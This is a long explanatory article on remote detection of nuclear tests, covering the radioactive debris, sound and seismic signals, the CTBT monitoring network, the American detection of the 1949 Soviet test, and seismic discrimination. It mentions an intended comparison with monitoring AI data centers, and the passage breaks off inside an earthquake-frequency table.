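# Detecting nuclear activity from a distance, from air sampling to seismic monitoring, and how it compares with detecting large-scale AI computing

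## What a nuclear explosion sends out, and who watches for it

Long-range detection means finding nuclear explosions, and the plants that make material for nuclear bombs, from outside the country responsible. It depends on physical signatures, which are measurable effects such as ground motion, sound, radioactive gas or heat. Some of these cross borders, and satellites can detect others. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions set off by states, over half of them American. Governments first built detection systems to secretly track each other's weapons programs, and later also needed them to check compliance with treaties that limit testing.

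The same approach now comes up in debates about international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). The data centers that train the largest AI models use a lot of electricity and give off heat, and outsiders may be able to measure both.

### Where the energy and debris go

A nuclear explosion releases its energy in a small fraction of a second. The usual measure of that energy is yield, the mass of TNT that would release the same amount, so a one-kiloton explosion releases as much energy as 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The energy takes the form of blast, heat and nuclear radiation, in proportions that vary with the yield, the location of the burst and the surroundings, according to a handbook chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The explosion also leaves radioactive debris. Much of the debris's radioactivity comes from fission products, the atoms left over when uranium or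 plutonium nuclei split.

The effects that reach a distant instrument depend on where the explosion happens. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study of how well the United States could monitor a test ban, distinguishes between explosions in the atmosphere, underground, underwater and in space.

In the air, the blast creates a shock wave that weakens with distance into ordinary sound. Air absorbs high pitches much faster than low ones, so the sound that arrives thousands of kilometres away is infrasound, which is too low for humans to hear. About 35 percent of the energy leaves as a burst of heat, according to Atomic Archive's *Basic Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, and satellites can detect the accompanying flash of light. The debris cools into fine particles, which drift on the wind with radioactive gases. An explosion at ground level also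 digs a crater and throws up soil that comes back down as fallout. If the explosion is high enough that its fireball doesn't touch the ground, it produces hardly any immediate fallout.

An underground nuclear explosion melts and cracks the surrounding rock, and the shock travels through the Earth as seismic waves. The rock traps most of the debris, which would reveal details of the bomb, so a state with something to hide has a reason to test underground. Some gas can still leak out through fractures. Radioactive xenon is the most useful of these gases for monitoring because it barely reacts with anything on its way to the surface.

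Water carries sound far better than air does. In a layer of the deep ocean called the SOFAR channel, sound can cross thousands of kilometres with little loss, as the CTBTO explains in *HA08 North repaired*. (The CTBTO, based in Vienna, builds and runs the monitoring network of the 1996 test-ban treaty.) Hydrophones, or underwater microphones, record the sound of an underwater explosion directly. Some of the explosion's energy also enters the seabed and travels as seismic waves, and debris can escape into the water and the air.

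In space there is no air to carry a blast or block radiation, so X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons travel outward freely, and satellites can record them along with the flash. Gamma rays that strike the upper atmosphere set off electric currents there, which produce an electromagnetic pulse, a very short and intense burst of radio energy. The Earth's magnetic field traps some of the debris.

### From a signal to a culprit

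Suppose seismometers in five countries register a faint tremor. Noticing this signal is called detection. Analysts then use the differences in arrival time to locate the source. The next step is identification, or establishing what kind of event caused the signal. The shape of the waves may tell analysts that it was an explosion, but quarry blasts are explosions too, and proof that this one was nuclear usually has to come from radioactive debris. Attribution, or establishing who was responsible, is easy if the location is well inside one country and can be very hard if it is in the open ocean.

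Detecting and locating a nuclear test usually takes more than one kind of instrument. Radioactive debris revealed the first Soviet test in 1949, and sound records helped American analysts place it inside the Soviet Union, according to Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*.

Analysts can miss a real test or raise a false alarm over an innocent event. Innocent events that produce similar signals make up the background, and when tests are rare, background events far outnumber them. Suppose a network records 10,000 earthquakes and quarry blasts in a year, plus one secret nuclear test. If the analysts' rule for suspicious events flags 90 percent of tests of that size and 1 percent of innocent events, they will have about 100 false alarms and a 90 percent chance of flagging the real test. A stricter rule might flag only 0.1 percent of innocent events, which cuts the false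 alarms to about ten, but it might also flag only 60 percent of tests, which raises the chance of a miss from 10 percent to 40 percent. Changing the rule only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the analysts need better instruments or a second kind of signal.

A weapons program may need more than one test, so monitoring with a 40 percent chance of missing each test can still have a good chance of detecting the program. If the chance of a miss is independent for each test, the chance of missing three in a row is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent. That figure is probably too low, since a state that has found a good hiding place will presumably use it again. The National Research Council describes the aim of monitoring as putting potential violators at risk of detection, which does not require catching every test.

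A detection threshold is the smallest event that a method detects with a stated probability. If that probability is 90 percent, the test in the example is right at the threshold under the looser rule and below it under the stricter one. Lowering a threshold brings in more background events, because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones.

Thresholds vary widely between settings. The National Research Council reports estimates from a 2002 study for the treaty's monitoring network once complete. Underwater, the network would detect a test as small as one tonne. Underground, it would detect tests as small as 10 to 100 tonnes, but below a few kilotons it might take inspectors at the site to confirm that the explosion was nuclear. The smallest underground explosion that analysts could confirm as nuclear from afar is therefore more than ten times as large as the smallest the network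 would detect. In the atmosphere, analysts could establish that a test was nuclear above 500 to 1,000 tonnes.

### What states have banned

Monitoring came before any of the bans. The main steps were these:

- 1948: The US Air Force created a secret office, AFOAT-1, to run the Atomic Energy Detection System and discover foreign tests. No treaty limited testing at the time.
- 1963: The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed in the Limited Test Ban Treaty to stop testing in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. They went on testing underground. China and France stayed out, and the last known atmospheric test was a Chinese one in 1980.
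- 1974: The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. It took effect only in 1990. Under a cap of this kind, monitors have to estimate how large a test was as well as notice it.
- 1996: The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) banned all nuclear explosions. Negotiations in Geneva, where every state had a veto, ended in August without unanimity, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. The UN General Assembly then adopted the text by a vote on 10 September, and 71 states signed it on the first day it was open, 24 September.

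The CTBT sets no minimum yield. The Arms Control Association notes that the five nuclear-armed states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty all interpret the CTBT as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some banned explosions will therefore always be too small to detect from a distance.

The treaty is also not in force. It takes effect only after ratification by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2, which took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but ratifications from nine of the 44 were still missing, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.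 Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Signatories already have a legal duty to respect the treaty's object and purpose, as the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) points out, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

In practice, testing has nearly stopped. North Korea set off the last declared test in September 2017, and in January 2026 the CTBTO marked the longest period without a test since 1945. That restraint now looks less secure. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny, as Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nobody has independently confirmed the accusations, one of which concerns a small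 seismic event in China in June 2020.

### The International Monitoring System

The CTBTO already runs the treaty's network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), on a provisional basis. The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* lists them by type. The table compares that plan with the number of facilities certified by the end of 2025, as reported in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Certification is a formal check of a facility's equipment and performance. The last column gives the average availability of data from certified stations in 2024, from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

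| Type of facility | Signal | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data available, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | Ground waves | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground waves | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Infrasound | Low-frequency sound in air | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in water | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles | 80 | 73 | 95.5% |
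| (of which also noble gas) | Radioactive xenon | (40) | (26) | 87.3% |
| Radionuclide laboratories | Samples from stations | 16 | 14 | – |
| Total | | 337 | 307 | |

The total was still 307 in July 2026. On 5 October, the CTBTO certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica (University of Alaska Fairbanks, *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, 2026), which brings the total to 308 if nothing else has changed.

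The primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously. Many are arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area, and the order in which a wave reaches the sensors shows its direction. The auxiliary stations also record continuously, but analysts normally request their data only after the primary stations have detected something. Host countries pay for the upkeep of auxiliary stations.

A certified station can still fail. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified, but half of the station at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean sent no data from 2014, when a seabed cable broke, until a repair ship restored it in June 2026. According to the CTBTO, the repair made the hydroacoustic network the first part of the IMS in which every station was fully operational. The larger gap is in noble gas detection, where 14 of the 40 planned systems still lack certification. This gap is especially important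 because leaking gas is often the only debris that escapes from an underground test.

Aging equipment is also becoming a problem. The CTBTO warns that it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life, and its member states have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 in nominal terms. The 2025 budget was about $139 million.

All IMS data goes to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where analysts combine the seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic records into a bulletin of events and their locations. They also issue a version that leaves out events that look, with high confidence, like earthquakes. The IMS detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But the treaty leaves it to the member states, not the CTBTO, to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion and who was behind it. All member states can access the data.

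### National systems

The largest known national counterpart is the US Atomic Energy Detection System, which AFOAT-1, now the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), began to build in 1948. The system's early methods included detecting sound and seismic waves and collecting debris. According to a memorandum that Burr describes, American officials told Canadian officials in 1957 that the system had trouble with tests at high altitude and in earthquake-prone regions, and that its yield estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two.

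The system grew because of the 1963 treaty. President John F. Kennedy's administration had promised a sceptical Senate that it would police the ban effectively, and under Project Clear Sky the Defense Department began to install air filters in US embassies, sometimes without the host government's consent. After China's first test in October 1964, the United States asked Pakistan for standing permission to fly air-sampling missions from its bases. Pakistan's president, Mohammed Ayub Khan, refused because the country could not risk making more enemies.

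National systems can also look for signs of a test before it happens. In 1964, satellite photographs of the Chinese site helped Secretary of State Dean Rusk announce the test several weeks ahead. But in 1998 the CIA missed the preparations for India's tests, although AFTAC's seismic stations recorded the explosions.

The IMS has no satellites, so detecting the flash, the radiation in space and the electromagnetic pulse is left to national systems. The treaty also fixes the locations of IMS stations to cover the globe evenly, while AFTAC can concentrate on the countries that worry the US government. For these reasons the National Research Council judged the American system superior, but it added that secrecy limits the system's use in diplomacy. If a government bases an accusation of testing on classified data, others have to take the claim on trust. IMS data are available to other states,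 which can check them, and some IMS stations are in places where the United States could not readily put its own. When the Council wrote, the two systems shared 22 seismic and three hydroacoustic stations, and American analysts could also use thousands of stations that belong to neither, including seismometers that other institutions run to study earthquakes.

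## Catching bomb debris in the air: the Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union set off its first nuclear bomb at 7 a.m. on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan, and said nothing about it. President Harry Truman announced the explosion 25 days later. The evidence was radioactive dust, which American scientists had found on filter papers from aircraft over the North Pacific and in rainwater from Alaska. Routine collection had begun only that spring, and its staff were working with estimates that the first Soviet test would come no earlier than 1951.

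### Building the system

Lewis Strauss, a former Wall Street banker with little scientific training, joined the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, in 1947. Within about a week he asked what the armed forces were doing to detect Soviet tests. They were doing nothing, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996) by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, who all worked on the Navy's part of the later search. *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, had assumed somebody was monitoring for them. Strauss pointed out that if neither the Army nor the Navy took the job, the AEC would have to ask Congress for planes and pilots. Congress would then discover that the country had no monitoring.

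The Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, saw three possible ways to detect a nuclear explosion: by its ground waves, sound or debris. None of these methods was ready, and the group's director thought a working system would take two years. On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the task to the Army Air Forces, two days before they became the independent US Air Force. His order came with no money or priority, according to *The Detection of Joe 1* (1966) by Northrup and Rock, who helped run the program. A small Pentagon office took on the work and became AFOAT-1 in 1948.

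Many physicists doubted that catching bomb debris in the air could succeed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the first atomic bombs, thought that an explosion high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to catch. In December 1947, an advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that the necessary techniques existed, even potentially.

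Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of Tracerlab, a two-year-old Boston company that made radiation instruments, found a reason to think otherwise. In January 1948, one of the company's engineers was repairing equipment at an Army laboratory when he heard that the Army was about to buy much more of it for a secret purpose. Henriques went to investigate, guessed the purpose, and offered to supply staff as well as instruments. After a planning meeting that March, he spent most of a night on calculations and concluded that the hot vapour from a bomb would cool and condense into particles large enough for a filter to trap.

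### A trial run on American bombs

In April and May 1948, the United States tested three bombs, with yields between about 18 and 49 kilotons, at Eniwetok in the Marshall Islands. The test series was called Sandstone. The Air Force used it to try every detection method that seemed feasible, under the name Operation Fitzwilliam. Two Army teams pointed telescopes at the Moon in case it reflected the flash, according to *To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009).

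Most of the methods failed at long range. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948) gives limits of about 800 kilometres for seismographs and 1,000 for radiation counters on the ground. Sound detectors reached between 1,600 and 2,700 kilometres, still not far enough to detect a test deep inside the Soviet Union. But aircraft carrying filters followed the debris of the first Sandstone bomb as far as Tripoli, about halfway around the world.

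The equipment was a box under the fuselage of a B-29 bomber, where a gun turret had been. It held two sheets of paper developed for protection against chemical weapons. At cruising speed, about 13 cubic metres of air passed through each sheet every minute, and the paper caught about 85 percent of the radioactive particles, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam, Volume II* (1948).

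The Sandstone filter papers also supported Henriques's calculation. When laid on photographic film, they left small, sharp spots. Scientists had assumed that the fission products would stay as separate atoms and stick to dust in the air, which would have darkened the film evenly. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol IV* describes how Tracerlab isolated 300 of the particles that made the spots and found that most were spheres, between 2 and 45 thousandths of a millimetre across. The fission products had condensed together with the vaporised bomb and its steel tower, so each sphere contained a huge number of fission-product atoms, enough for a chemist to work with.

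Two sources of false alarms also turned up. The first was radon and thoron, natural radioactive gases from the ground whose decay products collect on filters just as bomb debris does. Most of this natural activity fades within hours or days, so technicians can recognise it by measuring the same filter several times, but in 1948 they measured nearly every filter only once. The second was contamination of the planes. Weeks after the last Sandstone explosion, filters from routine flights out of Guam still showed fission products because particles from the tests had lodged in the aircraft and their filter boxes.

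Sandstone was also an easy test of airborne filtering, because the Air Force knew when and where each bomb would explode and could place its planes accordingly. Its own report listed that advance knowledge first among the conditions under which the method had worked.

### The first 111 alerts

By the spring of 1949 the Air Force was routinely operating an interim network. Weather planes flew from Alaska to the North Pole and back, and between Alaska and Japan, across the winds that would carry debris out of the Soviet Union. They were already making such flights to record the weather, so carrying filters added little work. When a plane landed, technicians wrapped its filter papers around a Geiger counter. If the reading was high enough, they sent the papers to a new Tracerlab laboratory in Berkeley, California, for chemical analysis.

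AFOAT-1 first set the alert threshold for filter papers from aircraft at 100 counts per minute. It cut this to 50 on 1 August 1949, after gaining more experience of the normal background. Staff treated every alert as a possible Soviet test. By the end of August there had been 111, and Northrup and Rock attribute them all to volcanic eruptions, earthquakes or ordinary variations in background radioactivity. The analysts also found that some of the B-29s were still carrying contamination from Eniwetok. The false alarms gave Tracerlab's chemists months of practice.

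### Alert 112

On 3 September a WB-29, the weather version of the B-29, flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska. The crew, who had not been told what the plane's filter papers were for, changed them about every three hours and had to depressurise the plane to do it.

One filter paper, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave a reading of 85 counts per minute. This was 35 above the threshold and set off Alert 112. A month earlier, the threshold was higher and the same reading would not have set off an alert. But a second filter paper from the same flight gave a reading of 153, which was above both thresholds, so there would probably have been an alert even without the change.

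The news reached AFOAT-1's data center in Washington on a Saturday evening, at the start of a holiday weekend. The center still had a classified chart from Friday's intelligence briefing that listed 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. The staff had technicians in Alaska measure the radioactivity of the first filter paper repeatedly. Natural radioactivity would soon have died away, and with each new measurement they plotted, the staff grew more certain that they were seeing fresh fission products.

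They could not tell whether the plane had crossed the front of a radioactive cloud or its tail, so they searched on both sides, sending one flight from Alaska to Hawaii on Sunday and another from California to Alaska on Monday. Also on Monday, a plane from Guam recorded 1,000 counts per minute at 10,000 feet. Between 3 and 16 September the Air Force flew 92 special missions, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The missions collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute.

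Tracerlab called at 3:30 a.m. on 7 September to report that it had found barium and cerium, and again before nine to report molybdenum. All three are common products of fission, and the amounts were far too large to have come from a natural source.

The CIA was more cautious. Its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent a short memorandum on 9 September, published as *Report of Surveilance* (1949), with four possible explanations: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford that had drifted west and then back east, or waste or an accident at a Soviet bomb plant. An eruption could not account for the chemistry that Tracerlab had reported two days earlier, although a volcano had reportedly erupted in the islands north of Japan on 2 September, the day before the flight. An accident at a Soviet plant was harder to dismiss, because reactors also make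 fission products.

### Dating the debris

The chemists could learn more by working out when the debris had formed. The simplest way is to measure how its total radioactivity declines. In theory, the activity of mixed fission products falls roughly in proportion to 1/t^1.2, where t is the time since the explosion. But in the Sandstone samples the measured exponent was 1.0, so this method gave only a rough date.

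A better method compares two fission products that decay at different speeds. The activity A of each one falls exponentially:

A = A₀ e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2 / half-life

Dividing the activity of the faster-decaying product (1) by that of the slower one (2) gives a ratio R, which also falls exponentially from its starting value R₀:

R = R₀ e^(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t)

Solving for the time gives the age of the debris:

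t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

A ratio is useful because it does not depend on how much debris the filter caught. A filter that catches half as much debris has half as much of both products, provided that they travelled together. Scientists get the starting ratio by measuring material with a known history, such as uranium they have irradiated themselves.

Barium-140, for example, has a half-life of 12.75 days, so its λ is 0.0544 per day. Zirconium-95 has a half-life of 64 days and a λ of 0.0108. The difference is 0.0436. If the ratio of barium to zirconium has dropped to half its starting value, then t = 0.693 / 0.0436, or about 16 days.

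By the same formula, a 5 percent error in the measured ratio moves the date by 0.05 / 0.0436 days, or a little over one day. Pairing zirconium with molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of about 66 hours, reduces that shift to about five hours. But molybdenum-99 also decays sooner, so it is useful only if the sample reaches the laboratory quickly.

These numbers cast doubt on the well-known story, told in Invention & Technology, that Tracerlab dated the explosion to midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, an hour from the true time. Even with molybdenum, that would have required a ratio accurate to about 1 percent, from faint samples and with an uncertain starting value. If Tracerlab did name the right hour, luck probably played a part. Burr (2009), who collected declassified documents on the case, reports that AFOAT-1 itself put the explosion between 27 and 30 August. Gordin adds that American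 officials settled on 27 August as the most likely date and kept to it until the mid-1950s.

### Rainwater and British flights

The Naval Research Laboratory in Washington had developed a second way to collect debris. Early in 1948 its physicists noticed that a radiation detector on their roof gave higher readings when it rained. Its chemists then borrowed the city waterworks' method of adding aluminium sulphate to water, which makes fine particles clump together and sink. They could reduce a large tank of rainwater to a little sludge and search that for fission products.

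In June 1948 the Naval Research Laboratory tested whether it could find bomb debris in rainwater, using old water from cisterns in the Virgin Islands. It reduced 2,500 gallons to five gallons of sludge, which contained yttrium and cerium in the right proportions for fallout from the American Sandstone tests. The Navy classified the report so highly that two of the people who wrote it were at first not allowed to read it. In July a chemist sampled ponds in the Aleutian Islands and on Kodiak, in Alaska, and found no fission products. The laboratory concluded that the Soviet Union had not exploded a bomb in the air in the past several years.

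By April 1949 the Navy was collecting rain on 1,000-square-foot aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak. The roofs had to be new because the laboratory's old one had absorbed fallout from American tests and released a little with every shower. The Navy asked for $80,000 to build the network for this project, called Rainbarrel, while AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million for its flights, according to Friedman and colleagues. The Air Force fairly objected that the method would fail if no rain fell on a station at the right moment, although in practice the Navy always got rain when it needed it.

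The rain stations helped identify both a false alarm and a real test. In mid-August 1949 AFOAT-1 warned the laboratory of a possible test, but the Navy's instruments picked up no bomb debris, and the alarm turned out to be false. In September they picked up plenty of debris. An air monitor in Washington gave a high reading on 10 September, and the chemists sampled the next rain three days later. On Kodiak the detector responded strongly to rain from 6 September onward. The Kodiak samples gave tens of thousands of counts per minute, so the chemists did not analyse a much weaker filter paper that the Air Force had sent them. Their report of 22 September dated the fission to "probably not earlier than 24 August". This was less precise than AFOAT-1's date, but it came from a different laboratory and collection method.

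By then the cloud had crossed North America. With Truman's permission, American officials told the British on 10 September that radioactive air was about to pass north of Scotland. Burr notes that without the warning the British might have missed important evidence, because their next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September. The British sent up extra planes on two routes. On comparable flights, their best filters collected roughly 20 times as much radioactivity as they had from any of the Sandstone bombs.

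AFOAT-1 also sent a sample to Los Alamos, where Roderick Spence's group found fission products that were probably no more than a month old. This check was not fully independent, because Spence had helped Tracerlab develop its methods.

### Ruling out a reactor accident

Reactors and bombs both split atoms, so finding barium or cerium does not show which was the source. A bomb makes all its fission products in an instant, so every pair of them should give the same date. A reactor makes them over months, during which the short-lived ones decay almost as fast as they form while the long-lived ones accumulate.

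Tracerlab distinguished a bomb from a reactor accident by calculating when several fission products had formed. It accepted an explosion as the cause only if these dates, which its staff called "radioactive birthdays", all agreed. Debris from a reactor would give conflicting dates. If a reactor ran steadily for 100 days and then burst, a chemist who tested the debris that same day and assumed it came from a bomb would date the explosion to about 28 days earlier using the ratio of barium-140 to zirconium-95, but to about 8 days earlier using the ratio of molybdenum-99 to barium-140. The dates from the September samples agreed. John Manley, a senior AEC scientist, later recalled that by 14 September 95 percent of the experts studying the data were convinced that a bomb was responsible.

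From the debris, AFOAT-1 also concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a shell of natural uranium, much like the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. This conclusion depended partly on neptunium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. Tracerlab had no calibration for neptunium, so Los Alamos irradiated material over the weekend of 10 September and had it delivered on Monday. Meanwhile, the Navy's chemists separated a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak rain. It gave only about 10 counts per minute, and a colleague identified it by the length of its alpha-particle tracks in photographic emulsion. A later analysis of the isotopes in plutonium from this rainwater pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident. Northrup and Rock place that result after Truman's announcement, so at the time the case against an accident rested mainly on the fission products.

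### From the panel to the announcement

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence. Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war, chaired the panel, and its members included Oppenheimer, who had called the search for distant fission products nonsense the year before. The panel heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. On 20 September it reported that the evidence was consistent with a bomb similar in composition to the first American one, a plutonium device tested in New Mexico in 1945.

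The panel could say much less about where the bomb had exploded. Meteorologists had traced the cloud backward along the winds, but they had no Soviet weather data for its first few days. For much of the route they used the geostrophic wind, a theoretical value calculated from air pressure and the Earth's rotation, which can be wrong by 25 percent. They could place the explosion only between 35 and 170 degrees east, from just west of Moscow to the Soviet Pacific coast. Analysts searched the sound and seismic records of late August and at first found nothing. They later examined the sound records more closely and found weak signals at two stations, which indicated an explosion at Semipalatinsk with a yield of about 20 kilotons.

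On 23 September officials met at the White House to discuss a public statement. Some wanted to wait a few days for a fuller chemical analysis. Then Truman's secretary, after a telephone call, told the meeting that a rumour of the test was about to reach the newspapers, so the statement had to go out at once. Truman announced that an "atomic explosion" had occurred in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks", but gave no date or hint of how he knew. American officials kept secret for more than a dozen years their discovery that it was a plutonium bomb. But the Soviet government soon learned from its spies at the British Embassy how the Americans had detected the test.

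### The failed forecast

American intelligence had been watching the Soviet program by other means and expected the first bomb years later than it came. In July 1948 Hillenkoetter told Truman that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 but that the most probable date was mid-1953. A joint estimate by several agencies gave the same dates in July 1949, six weeks before the test. The CIA's analysts repeated mid-1953 in a paper of 20 September, 17 days after the first radioactive filter and the same day Bush's panel reported.

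Burr gives several reasons for the error. Soviet security was very tight, and the analysts did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American bomb project. The CIA's analytical office also treated the subject as marginal and ignored some of the evidence it had. The agency's agents had obtained details of a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany that produced distilled calcium, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal.

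In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the estimate had been off by only "a few months". That was true only of the earliest date in the estimate. The test came nearly four years before the date the analysts had called most probable.

The contrast is a strong argument for collecting physical evidence even when experts expect to find nothing. The filters worked without anyone guessing the Soviet timetable, but they could not replace a forecast because they detected the bomb only after it had exploded. By then the United States could no longer prevent it and had less time to prepare than a good forecast would have given. Analysts also could not tell from the debris how many more bombs the Soviet Union could make. In October the Air Force assumed that the Soviet Union could already attack the northwestern United States, but the Soviets had only a handful of usable weapons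 as late as the end of 1951.

### How nearly the system was not ready

The wrong forecast also made it harder to pay for the detection system. AFOAT-1 asked for $30 million for its first year of research and development, but the Pentagon's Research and Development Board cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million. The board's atomic energy committee, initially led by Oppenheimer, refused to fund work on sound detection because it considered this unpromising. Meanwhile, the Navy had about 75 radiation detectors in 1948, including one in a physicist's attic and another in a backyard, but that September it decided to keep only those at naval stations. Friedman and colleagues believe that most of the American stations would have detected the Soviet test.

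In the spring of 1949 the board appointed another panel to review the program. The panel recommended limiting the research and cutting the budget for the new financial year to $1.7 million below what AFOAT-1 had already committed. Officials approved this, and by 16 September the board had ordered a stop to further spending. AFOAT-1, which was then analysing the debris of a Soviet bomb, persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order.

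If the cuts had come earlier, the United States might have missed the Soviet test. It might also have missed the test if the Soviet leaders had hidden the debris, but they had no reason to, because they did not know that the Americans could detect a test. Once they knew, they could test underground, and American monitors would then have to rely on detecting ground waves, a method that had worked poorly at Sandstone. Ellis Johnson, who directed the trials there, estimated about a 50 percent chance of distinguishing a major explosion from an earthquake.

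## Telling an underground explosion from an earthquake

In September 1957 the United States set off a nuclear bomb, in a test called Rainier, in a tunnel in Nevada. It was the first nuclear explosion that stayed completely underground, and it left no cloud for aircraft to sample. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect in 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom tested only underground, and seismology became the main way to monitor their tests. The biggest difficulty was telling explosions from earthquakes.

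In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. They proposed a network of about 170 stations on land and 10 on ships. The Rainier test was almost their only evidence of how strong a signal a contained nuclear explosion produces. That October, new American tests produced weaker waves for their yield than the experts had assumed, so more earthquakes would resemble a test of any given size.

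In 1959 the US Defense Department started Vela Uniform, a large research program to deal with such problems. It paid for test explosions, new instruments and about 120 stations around the world with identical seismometers, so that seismologists could directly compare records from different continents. By 1988 researchers had carried out thousands of studies on how to tell explosions from earthquakes, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress.

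### From ground motion to a list of events

Wind, ocean waves and traffic constantly shake the ground slightly, and this noise limits what a seismometer can detect more than the instrument's sensitivity does. A detector must therefore look for a sudden rise above the noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the usual method, which the CTBTO's International Data Centre also uses. A computer averages the size of the ground motion over a short window, such as one second, and a long window, such as one minute, then divides the short-term average by the long-term one. When there is only noise, the ratio stays close to 1. When a wave arrives, the short-term average rises much faster than the long-term one, and if the ratio passes a set threshold, the computer records an arrival.

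Filtering a seismic record can reveal an explosion that an earthquake would otherwise hide. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example from Norway, where waves from a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union were still arriving when waves from a half-kiloton Soviet nuclear test reached the same instruments. The test is invisible on the standard low-frequency record but stands out clearly on a record that keeps only the high frequencies, because a small explosion produces proportionally more of them than a large, distant earthquake does.

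An array of n sensors can detect weaker signals than a single sensor. A wave from a distant event reaches each sensor at a slightly different time, so software shifts the recordings to line up the wave, then adds them. The signal becomes n times as large, but the noise differs between sensors and partly cancels, so it becomes only about √n times as large. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of about √n. In theory, an array of 16 sensors can detect a wave four times weaker than one sensor could, although the real gain is somewhat smaller because the wave's shape varies slightly between sensors.

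In July 1985 the NORESS array in Norway recorded a Soviet test of only 0.25 kilotons from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. Ringdal (1990) estimated that the array could detect tests of about 0.1 kilotons at the same site. In October 1994 China tested a bomb at its Lop Nor site, more than 5,000 kilometres from the array, and the signal was 1,231 times as strong as the noise. NORSAR's *The Lop Nor nuclear explosions of 10 June and 7 October 1994* (1994) calculates that NORESS could have detected an event 2.5 units smaller in body-wave magnitude (mb), a logarithmic measure of an event's size based on waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Each unit means a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so the smaller event's waves would have been about 1/300 the size.

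But a station's sensitivity changes from day to day. A Chinese test of almost the same size in June 1994 produced less than half the October test's signal-to-noise ratio at NORESS. The June test fell within Norwegian working hours and the snowmelt season, while the October test came before dawn.

To identify a seismic event, the computer looks for a place and time that would explain the wave arrivals at several stations. It normally needs at least four arrival times because there are four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin). It starts with a trial location and time, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the trial values until the differences between the calculated and observed arrival times are as small as possible. Arrays also measure the direction the waves came from, which helps to decide which arrivals belong to the same event.

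Analysts then check the automatic results. At the International Data Centre, according to Kitov, about 60 percent of the events in the final bulletin started on the automatic list, and analysts find others by searching the records. This review matters because the automatic results can be wrong. NORSAR reports that its automatic location for the October 1994 test was wrong because the computer had treated a later part of the wave train as a separate arrival. However, review does not always improve the location. For the June 1994 test, an automatic system that combined several northern European arrays put the explosion roughly 100 kilometres from the position that a worldwide network gave, and the analysts' corrected position was no closer. The likely reason is that all the arrays were on the same side of the test site, so small errors in timing or direction could shift the calculated position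 a long way.

### What separates the two

The Office of Technology Assessment gives approximate numbers of earthquakes per year:

| Magnitude (mb) of at least | Worldwide | Soviet Union and its coastal waters | Soviet land only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 170,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
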